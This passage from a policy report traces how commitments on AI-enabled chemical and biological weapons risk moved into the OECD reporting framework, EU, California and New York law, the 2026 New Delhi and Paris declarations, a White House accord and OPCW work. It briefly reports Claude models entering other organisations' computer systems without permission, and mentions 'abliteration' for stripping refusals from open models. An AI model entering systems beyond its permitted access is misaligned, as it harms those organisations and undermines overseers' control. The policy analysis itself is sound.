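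Chris Painter of METR warned that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's rivals were already racing when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and paragraph IV of those commitments makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic is not known to have withdrawn its signature. It could reply that it still sets its own thresholds, as the text allows, but a promise to stop means little if the company may reconsider it whenever stopping would put it at a disadvantage.

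The signatories also agreed to explain changes to their approach publicly. Their record on this is fairly good.

| Revision | Change | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Yes, with a list of changes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Yes, in its change log |
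| Google, September 2025 | New wording for the CBRN threshold | In general terms |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Unilateral pause commitment dropped | Yes, at length |
| Anthropic, by August 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | Yes, in its risk report |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that OpenAI's list of revisions did not mention a change to its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before first having to meet it.

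Companies have also been late to publish their safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) found that the card was still missing on 9 April, a week after Google had called it "forthcoming", and that OpenAI had published its card for deep research weeks after launch. Google said it had tested the model before release. In Paragraph VII, companies had promised transparency about such tests but set no deadline, so users had the model before outsiders could check the results.

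## 2025 and 2026: G7 reporting and binding rules

When the G7 leaders published the Hiroshima code in 2023, they promised to find a way to monitor whether developers followed it. The result was a voluntary questionnaire, which the OECD opened in February 2025. The OECD does not fact-check the answers. The European Union, California and New York have also passed laws that cover some of the same topics and carry fines.

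### What the OECD asks and what it checks

The OECD tested the questionnaire on 20 organisations in ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the American policy group CAIDP. AI companies also contributed to the design. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page describes the work as "informed by leading AI developers".

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest outside study of the first round of reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may file a report if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has endorsed the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Zhipu, a Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments, could not file a report.

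Filers answer 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from red-teaming to digital literacy. The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has no question about CBRN weapons, though they come first in the code's list of risks. The closest question is how the organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", so a company could complete the form without mentioning weapons.

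The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the filing rules. Staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and being on the OECD's list does not certify that it complies with the code. The OECD can remove a company that gave false information or acted contrary to its report. But since staff do not verify the answers, the OECD would probably learn of a problem only from a journalist, a rival or a whistleblower.

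### What four frontier developers reported

The first reports went online on 22 April 2025. Four came from leading developers of frontier models, and only two of those four discussed chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions "evaluations to assess dual-use capabilities, including chemical, biological, cybersecurity, and model autonomy risks". The company refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for details, cites its tests with the British and American institutes, and describes its work on measuring CBRN risks as "widely influential".

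Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is more specific. It lists CBRN weapons as one of three "tracked high-risk capabilities", and Microsoft evaluates whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop and deploy one. Qualified outsiders take part in those evaluations before release. The company also repeated its promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

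Google's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does not mention chemical or biological weapons. Google listed the risks it tests for as "self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, child safety harms, and persuasion". The report does refer to the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which has a CBRN threshold, so the omission is probably a drafting accident. Even so, a reader who relied on the report alone would get the wrong idea of what Google tests.

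Anthropic (2025) answered most of the questions with a link. Its entire answer on how it classifies risks was "see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub". The ten-page filing does not mention CBRN weapons. Anthropic's separate document on its voluntary commitments describes capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and lists both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments as related promises. Within a month of filing, the company released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger CBRN protections.

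With links, a company can update one page instead of copying the same text into several forms. But if the company later changes that page, nobody can compare what it reported in 2025 with what it reports in 2026.

### The other filers

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had filed, and at least 19 of them do not build frontier models. Bogen and colleagues list all 24 in an appendix. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments. Some of the others, such as AI21 Labs and Preferred Networks, train their own language models, but these are less capable than the leading ones. The rest include Japanese telecoms companies, three firms with fewer than ten employees each and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The other 15 of the 20 Seoul signatories, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia, had not filed.

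A school has no reason to test for weapons uplift, and the G7 did not ask it to. Because the filers vary so widely, their total number is a poor measure of how many companies follow the CBRN part of the code.

The OECD analysed 20 of the reports in September 2025. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, has ten findings, none of which mentions CBRN weapons. The most relevant is that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Larger firms also tended to have more advanced evaluations. In its press release, the OECD (2025) confidently concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, although its staff had not verified the substance of the reports.

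Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify, and that companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Most companies also failed to distinguish current practices from plans. The developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detail, although they had the most staff to write the reports. The researchers recommended that reports show which parts an independent auditor has checked.

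The participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage companies from reporting. The argument has some merit, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But without some way to compare the answers, a company gains little by reporting careful testing for weapons risks.

### The 2026 questionnaire

In May 2026 the OECD replaced the form with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which does mention CBRN. The first question includes a box to tick if the organisation has set capability thresholds at which a model requires extra safeguards, with CBRN as the first example. Another question is whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part in the organisation's testing.

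A follow-up question covers how the organisation decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". A footnote cites the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments as a source of capability-based thresholds. A company with no formal thresholds may describe its decision-making process instead, so it can answer fully without stating a limit.

These additions came in a revision that the OECD (2026) presented mainly as a simpler form that would attract small and medium-sized firms and extend the reporting "beyond large model developers".

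More than 50 organisations promised to use the reporting framework. The OECD's list, published on 29 May, includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere, but not Anthropic or Google. Mistral had still not published a full safety framework at the time, and Cohere's framework has no CBRN threshold, so outsiders would learn something new from their answers to the new questions. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will inform the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

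### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. Since August 2025 it has required companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These rules apply wherever the company is based, so unlike the OECD's questionnaire they can cover Chinese developers. They also cover open-weight models that pose systemic risk.

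The European Commission published the general-purpose AI code of practice in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with those legal duties. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have the same duties and must show that they meet them in some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter contains the rules on weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code describes the CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by increasing the harm they could do. This description is broader than most company thresholds because it covers accidents, and help to experts as well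 as novices. The code also rules out a framework like Cohere's for signatories whose models fall under the chapter.

Signatories must write realistic scenarios for each risk and include open-ended testing, meant to reveal abilities nobody was looking for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as CBRN.

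Before release, a signatory must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. This is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, except that a regulator sees the reasoning. The public may not see it, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral, which signed the code, could therefore satisfy the EU without making its framework public.

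### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers cannot opt out of either law.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
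|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding regulation, with a voluntary code as one way to comply | Statute | Statute |
| CBRN risk | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Follows California |
| Minimum scale of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Follows California |
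| Who has the main duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Follows California |
| What they publish | Summaries, where necessary | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| What they report to officials | Their framework, model reports and serious incidents | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
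| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The fines differ greatly. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which officials cannot do under either American law.

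SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for dangerous help and comply with their own frameworks, but it does not set a threshold itself. A promise that was voluntary in Seoul is therefore enforceable in California once a company has written it into its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. The drawback is that fining companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its justification within 30 days. This addresses one of the complaints of Stelling and colleagues, who found that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker one without change logs and reasons.

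California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a library or a search engine. Companies have differed on whether information available from other models should be excluded too. Under California's definition, a developer cannot excuse its model's dangerous advice on the grounds that a rival's free chatbot already gives the same advice, though it arguably could under Amazon's threshold.

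The term "expert-level" is less clear. It seems to describe the quality of the help, not the skill of the person receiving it. A model that guides a beginner through basic steps might make an attack more likely without giving expert-level assistance, and most company thresholds focus on help to novices.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm caused with CBRN weapons. Hochul's amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Neither state now requires a company to withhold a dangerous model unless the company has promised to do so.

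Both state laws could still be overturned. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot overturn a statute by itself, so a court or Congress would have to act.

Biological design tools mostly fall outside all three sets of rules. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models, and the American laws apply to very large models built for general use. None of them restored the lower computing threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

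### Where the legal wording came from

The clearest borrowing is in recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the text that explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties. The recital refers to risks identified by unnamed "international approaches", including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. It then lists CBRN risks and lowered barriers to entry, followed by offensive cyber capabilities and, later, models that copy themselves. The Hiroshima code lists the same items in the same order and in very similar words.

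The timing also fits, since EU lawmakers reached their political agreement in December 2023, weeks after both texts appeared. The G7 had adapted its CBRN entry from the July 2023 commitments, so a sentence that companies agreed with the Biden White House entered European law with slight changes. The EU dropped the G7's reference to non-state actors, so the recital also covers help to governments.

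Seoul's influence on the laws is harder to document. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. It did not credit the Seoul commitments, although many of those frameworks exist because of them. Hochul described the RAISE Act as building on California's law, so any influence from Seoul probably reached New York through that law.

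Companies now have a practical reason to treat the different rules as one, because a company that met the EU code's more detailed requirements would have done much of the work needed to comply with California's SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code, with additions from existing company policies and SB 53.

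None of these laws cites the CWC, the BWC or Resolution 1540, and neither does the EU code. The CWC bans chemical weapons on any scale, but under California's SB 53 a nerve agent attack that killed ten people would not count as a catastrophe unless it also injured dozens more or caused enormous damage.

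## 2026: the New Delhi Declaration and the November Paris Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has more endorsements than any earlier summit text but does not mention chemical or biological weapons. In September, six American companies covered biosecurity and chemical threats in an accord with President Trump. In November, nine states and nine companies named CBRN misuse in the Paris Declaration.

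### The New Delhi text

The declaration, reprinted in full in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), has a section for each of the summit's seven themes, which include access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Weapons would belong under "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories note that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy. They also mention "security in AI systems", which most naturally means protecting the systems from attackers, rather than protecting people from attackers who use them.

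The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". The signatories cite no treaty or other international law, although they twice promise respect for national laws or national sovereignty. They do not name the earlier summits or the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out the same month.

Everything in the declaration is optional. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and the signatories "take note of" six initiatives, which does not commit them to anything. They do not mention a next summit, whereas the Bletchley signatories agreed to meet again.

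The last days of negotiation changed none of this. Officials sent a draft, Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to EU governments on 10 February, nine days before the date of the summit text. Its security passage is identical to the final one except for the spelling of "recognise" and "maximising". Elsewhere the editors corrected some grammar. In the final two weeks before Bletchley, by contrast, negotiators replaced "dangerous" with milder words. The New Delhi draft contained no such strong words. It was already marked "revised", however, so an earlier version may have contained more.

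### The company commitments and the Trusted AI Commons

Companies made two promises of their own in New Delhi, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune and The Asia Group reported that the companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns weapons. They mostly concern what happens after a model is released, such as who uses it and how well it works for them, whereas in Seoul companies had promised to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

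Published usage data would be a poor way to detect weapons work in any case. Ten people planning an attack among 100 million users would be one ten-millionth of the total, too few to show up in an average. A company finds such people by monitoring individual accounts, as Anthropic did when it blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons.

The language commitment bears more directly on weapons risk, though the companies did not say so. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in a language its developer tested less. The international network of AI institutes had already compared safeguards across languages in its second joint exercise. A company that took the New Delhi commitment seriously could include weapons refusals in its multilingual tests, but it could also meet the commitment by checking only that its model gives good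 answers in Hindi or Swahili.

The governments recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared platform for tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. The declaration describes it in one sentence and does not mention weapons. An open platform suits tests for bias or accuracy, but not detailed weapons tests, because the questions and model answers could help an attacker. AISI keeps its own questions private for a related reason. The Commons could still hold harmless proxy tests, such as the public set LAB-Bench, or advice on how to run an uplift study with a proper comparison group. Both would be useful to a country with no testing institute.

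### Wide endorsement and thin content

On 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and the total later reached 91. Bhavsar lists the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom among the 88. It was the first summit text since Bletchley that the United States, China and the United Kingdom had all endorsed.

India may have secured this agreement by leaving out anything controversial, and the text offers some support for that explanation. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the Trump administration had reportedly demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The New Delhi text mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and it addresses the environment only through energy efficiency and AI's use of natural resources. Washington therefore got nearly all of the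 omissions it had reportedly sought without success in Paris.

But none of those demands concerned weapons. The administration had told its testing centre to work on biosecurity and chemical weapons, and seven months after New Delhi it included both subjects in its accord with American companies. China belongs to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, and a Chinese standards committee had listed the spread of these weapons among the risks of AI. Nothing in the draft or the final text suggests that either government would have refused to sign the declaration because it mentioned these weapons.

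Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had rejected the 2025 statement partly because it did not address national security enough, and the New Delhi text is hardly stronger on this. The British government may have decided that refusing to sign a second time would do it more harm than signing a weak declaration.

The summit's agenda is probably a better explanation for the omission. India organised the summit around access and development, and the declaration's seven sections covered those subjects, so someone would have had to insist on adding a paragraph on nerve agents.

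India had a strong case for that agenda. The declaration opens with the principle that AI's promise "is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and it treats affordable connectivity as a precondition for everything else. Most of the endorsing countries do not build frontier models. A government whose schools and hospitals cannot afford AI has little influence over the thresholds that frontier companies set, so it has good reason to focus on prices and infrastructure. Wider access to research tools could also reduce biological risk by helping poorer countries detect and treat outbreaks.

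But the same countries are exposed to the risk. An epidemic that starts with a deliberate release would spread beyond the states with AI companies, and the poorest health systems would cope worst. Resolution 1540 also applies to all these countries, whether or not they have an AI industry.

The two agendas overlap on open models, where the declaration has a gap. The signatories welcome "open-source AI applications" where appropriate and the "wide-scale diffusion" of ways to use AI. Open models are cheap and adaptable, which makes them valuable to the countries India wanted to help, but users can also remove their safeguards. A sentence acknowledging both facts would have fitted the development agenda. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all accepted much blunter language about chemical and biological weapons in Seoul.

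### How the Paris Declaration came about

The Paris Declaration came from a one-day meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to Stanciuc, about 50 people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. President Macron said AI was advancing rapidly and posed "real risks to our collective security".

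No single event is named as the trigger. The signatories present the declaration as a continuation of earlier work, and Élysée, the French presidency's version, lists five examples:

- the G7's Hiroshima process
- the Seoul company commitments
- the "G7 Evian AI meeting"
- a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026
- a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

The November Paris Declaration lists the Seoul text that does not mention weapons but omits the Seoul ministers' statement, which does. It also leaves out the Bletchley and New Delhi summits and France's own summit of February 2025.

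The Paris signatories briefly mention the AI meeting at Evian, the site of the G7's 2026 summit, without describing any agreement that came out of it. They separately cite the Hiroshima process, and the G7 had named CBRN weapons in the Hiroshima code.

Macron posted afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, shared alerts about serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. This overstated the agreement, since the United States did not sign, though its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

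The Government of the Netherlands lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Of these, only the United Kingdom and France have hosted an AI summit. The other former hosts, South Korea and India, are not on the list, nor is Switzerland, the next host. The nine companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

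The companies face very different risks. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes video avatars, so a promise about weapons requires little of them. It requires more of Cohere, whose safety framework leaves out CBRN, and of Mistral, which had not published a full framework by June 2026.

### What the Paris signatories promised on weapons

The November Paris Declaration mentions chemical and biological weapons in the first of its three groups of commitments. States, researchers and developers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework's tests should focus particularly on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on models that escape human control. The declaration was the first text in the series to mention these weapons since the Seoul ministers' statement two and a half years earlier.

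The Paris text does not define "dangerous misuse", identify the attacker or specify how much help would be too much. The Seoul ministers were more precise, describing a capability to give non-state actors meaningful help with four stages of weapons work. The vaguer Paris phrase has one advantage, because it could include misuse by a government as well as by a terrorist. The Paris text also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which the ministers left out.

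The text does not refer to the CWC, the BWC, Resolution 1540 or international law. The signatories mention the Security Council only because it had met to discuss AI. All nine states belong to both conventions, so citing them would not have caused the difficulty it could have caused Israel at Bletchley. Five of the nine (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) had endorsed a citation in Seoul. The more likely reason for the omission is that nobody involved thought of the declaration as a document about weapons law. It is about managing AI models, and CBRN is one of the things to test for.

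The other commitments affect weapons risk to different degrees.

| Promise | Made by | Bearing on chemical and biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Publish "non-sensitive" test findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | Could make weapons tests comparable, but sensitive results stay private |
| Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Depends on whether an authority has set any for weapons |
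| Disclose each model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Would include a known ability to help with weapons |
| Build mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Covers only models "within their control", so not downloaded copies |
| Clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders | States, which "recognize the need" | Could apply to the careless developer whom weapons law barely reaches |
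| Improve the sharing of information on serious incidents | All signatories, who "recognize the value" | Names cyber and AI control incidents, but not CBRN |
| Protect whistleblowers | States | Would cover staff who know of alarming test results |

The promise of a standard format could be the most useful of these. Companies currently use different baselines to measure how much a model helps with weapons, so the same model can look dangerous by OpenAI's method and harmless by Amazon's. A common format that required every company to state its comparison group, number of participants and margin of error would make such differences visible. It would also have revealed the missing comparison group in Reflection's November exercise.

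If each company decides what is sensitive, it could classify every weapons result that way and publish nothing. AISI has shown that this is unnecessary by publishing scores and describing its methods while keeping the questions secret. The signatories could have made this practice their rule, but they set no rule and did not specify what the repository would contain.

The signatories want an alert system through which governments and companies share timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. It is odd that this description leaves out CBRN incidents, since CBRN is named as a priority for testing. A group caught using a model for biological weapons work would presumably still count as an early sign. Sharing such reports matters because several AI companies might see fragments of the same plot, since a user banned by one company can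 open an account with another.

The Paris Declaration discusses open models more than the New Delhi Declaration did. Developers acknowledged the danger of removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", which edits a model's internal weights so that it no longer refuses requests. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open development. The passage proposes no remedy for the danger. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open models, signed the declaration, and its rules on what people may upload could matter more than most governments' policies.

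### Follow-up without dates

The Paris signatories set no deadlines, named no secretariat or drafting group for the common framework, and did not agree to meet again or report on their progress. On incidents, they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The government thresholds planned in Seoul never materialized despite having a target date, so the Paris plan, which has none, starts from a weaker position.

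The nine signatory states mentioned an existing body that could do some of the work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They wrote that it could make test methods "more comparable and accessible" across regions. But they recognised its role without giving it a task, and they had no authority to direct it. Only four of the nine are members in their own right, and the United States, which is a member, did not sign. The network had also avoided weapons in its first three joint exercises.

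According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth and contains no shared risk limits. The complaint is correct about the text. A common framework could eventually include limits, but the word "threshold" does not appear in the declaration, and a developer could sign it without accepting that any level of weapons capability is too high. Defenders could reply that governments had already tried to start with thresholds and failed, and that they need comparable measurements before they can agree on a number. Measuring first and setting thresholds later is sensible, provided someone does both.

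As a next step, Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed in Paris. Its members would have to agree by consensus, so a specific sentence about weapons would be harder to get than it was among nine like-minded states.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

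Six weeks earlier, on 29 September 2026, the American companies missing from the Paris list had signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories were President Trump and six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, because Trump prefers that name for the technology. The accord is also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

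The signatories in Washington were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, but only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration. Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors what its models can do during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports.

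The Trump administration's instructions to CAISI list the same three risks in the same order, so the wording probably came from there. Chemical threats are named separately, whereas most companies do not single them out in their testing. Mascellino's account does not mention a weapons treaty.

The drafters seem to have been more concerned about recent incidents than about weapons. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own.

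The accord is stricter about checking than the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". It requires an outside auditor, and its internal team and board committee address the weak internal auditing that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025. In Mascellino's account, however, the accord sets no threshold and contains no promise to withhold a model. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's biological safeguards work as designed without judging whether the design is good enough.

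The accord also reflects a change in American policy since 2023. Under President Biden's order, since revoked, the results of biological tests went to the government, whereas under the accord they go to a company's own board. The accord is broader in that it also covers chemical threats, but it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

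The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | Firm promises by each company | Stated only as an aim |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | None |
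| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | Convene independent board members to check compliance |

These are the most precise deadlines in any of the 2026 texts, and they fall within weeks, but they are mostly for starting work. Stan points out that there is no deadline for an auditor to finish. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards are "internal", so each of the six companies could set a different minimum for the same biological risk.

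It is not yet clear how much of this work will concern weapons. The White House referred to controls around "critical areas" and stressed that models should not enter computer systems unexpectedly. The Chinese finance portal 中财网 reported in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) that the plans due in December will cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. If the companies follow the accord they signed, the published plans should also cover chemical threats.

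### The Geneva summit in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Neither the New Delhi nor the Paris signatories assigned any work to it.

The hosts could build on some existing material if they wanted to put weapons back on the agenda. The American companies' deadlines will have passed almost five months earlier, so delegates could ask which auditors examined biological and chemical safeguards and what standard they used. The Paris signatories could present a first version of their common framework, though they have not promised to. Switzerland endorsed the Seoul ministers' wording on chemical and biological weapons, including the treaty references, and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet in the same city.

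## 2024 to 2026: what reached the chemical and biological weapons treaty bodies

In May 2024, ministers at the Seoul AI summit cited the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540. The two conventions' bodies have since done much work on AI, but hardly any of it is visibly connected to the AI summits. The clearest reference to a summit is one sentence from a South Korean diplomat.

### South Korea at the OPCW

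South Korea was well placed to bring the Seoul text to the OPCW, having co-hosted the second AI summit with the United Kingdom in May 2024. That October, its chargé d'affaires, Hyejeong Ahn, mentioned hosting the summit in the statement *Emerging technologies*, delivered to the OPCW's Executive Council. Ahn did not say that ministers at the summit had named chemical weapons as a severe risk, or that they had cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Council oversees.

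Ahn said more about REAIM, a separate series of meetings on military AI, than about the AI summits. In the speech, Ahn named the document that REAIM participants had endorsed a month earlier and announced a related resolution at the UN General Assembly.

At the convention's annual conference in November 2025, the Republic of Korea credited the OPCW's secretariat and scientific advisers for their attention to AI in *Emerging technologies* (2025). In 2026, the OPCW held its annual workshop on the peaceful use of chemistry in Seoul and devoted it to AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul*. The location suggests that Korea may have influenced the choice of topic, but the workshop belongs to an existing series, and by then the OPCW had plenty of its own reasons to choose AI.

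### The OPCW's own path to AI

The OPCW advisers' report of March 2026 includes a history of the organisation's work on AI, which began well before Bletchley.

| Date | Step | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A workshop in Brazil discusses uses of AI | The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board |
| 2018 | The board recommends continued assessment of AI | The board's regular review of science |
| June 2022 | A two-day workshop covers AI in drug discovery and chemical synthesis | The 2018 recommendation |
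| February 2023 | The board recommends close monitoring of AI-assisted chemistry | The board's next regular review |
| April 2024 | Ten outside experts meet at the OPCW | The Director-General |
| July 2024 | The Executive Council makes emerging technologies a standing agenda item | A decision by the Council |
| October 2024 | 190 people attend a conference on AI and the convention in Rabat | Morocco and the OPCW |
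| January 2025 | A working group on AI begins a one-year mandate | A recommendation from the board |

Neither this history nor the report's 16 recommendations mentions Bletchley, Seoul, the company commitments or the Hiroshima code. Two OPCW documents from 2025 also trace the organisation's activities to its own earlier work and advice. One describes the Rabat conference as the result of its earlier discussions (OPCW, 2025), and the other attributes the working group to its scientific advisers (OPCW, 2025).

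The July 2024 agenda decision is the one most likely to show some influence from the Seoul summit, because the Council took it less than two months later. But Ahn, who welcomed the decision in October and had good reason to credit the summit, did not connect the two. The Director-General had also convened the expert meeting a month before the summit, so the subject was already moving up the OPCW's agenda.

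The working group had 15 members from 14 countries. The European Union and the United States helped fund its work. China, which had not endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, hosted one of the group's three meetings.

Half of the group's recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process members' declarations or train inspectors. Several others deal with misuse, including misuse of specialised software that plans chemical syntheses. The Seoul company commitments do not cover this software because they apply only to highly capable general-purpose models. The working group wants the OPCW to keep a list of the software's vendors, paying particular attention to products that anyone can use without checks, and to make the vendors aware of the risks under the convention.

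The group also recommended a list of indicators, such as unusual patterns of queries or purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, to help national authorities recognise misuse. The list is still only a proposal, and the group suggested expert workshops to write it. Unlike the thresholds companies apply before release, the indicators would help someone notice a suspicious user afterwards. The company that runs the software would often hold the evidence, so the list would work much better if companies agreed to use it too.

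Campaigners wanted the convention's members to act faster. At the November 2025 conference, *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) called for "proactive measures" against AI-driven threats.

### The biological weapons talks

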